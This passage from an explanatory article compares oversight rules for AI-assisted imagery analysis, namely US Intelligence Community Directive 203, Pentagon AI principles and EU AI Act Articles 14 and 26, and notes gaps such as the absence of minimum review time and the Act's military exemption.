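In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for analysis by the intelligence agencies. The 2015 version, which Pierson still cites in 2026, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain how uncertain they are and why, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. The directive covers the finished analysis and contains no procedure for checking a detector.

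For a flagged vehicle, the directive would call for a statement such as "Software marked the object as a launcher. The analyst measured it at 12 metres in two images and judges that it is probably a launcher, though a fuel lorry of that length is possible." This lets a reader distinguish the software's output from the analyst's contribution. In the Chinese ship case, officials reportedly had to examine the report closely to discover that AI had helped to produce it. If the directive applied to that report, the report probably fell short of the requirement on sources and methods.

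The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to exercise appropriate judgement. But according to Schuler, CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, and organisations follow different procedures.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, a category the Act defines by use, so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on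 it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These articles cover reviewers' knowledge and authority, but they don't set a minimum time per decision or require a blind first read. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may also achieve less than legislators hope, since an explicit warning didn't measurably help Sandia's participants catch the detector's misses.

The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An office covered by the Act should check the amended timetable before relying on these dates.

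Article 14 of the EU AI Act won't apply to many imagery offices. A detector that looks for cleared forest is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A European defence ministry can therefore run a target detector without complying with Article 14. If a border agency later used the same software to recognise people crossing a frontier, the exemption would no longer apply.
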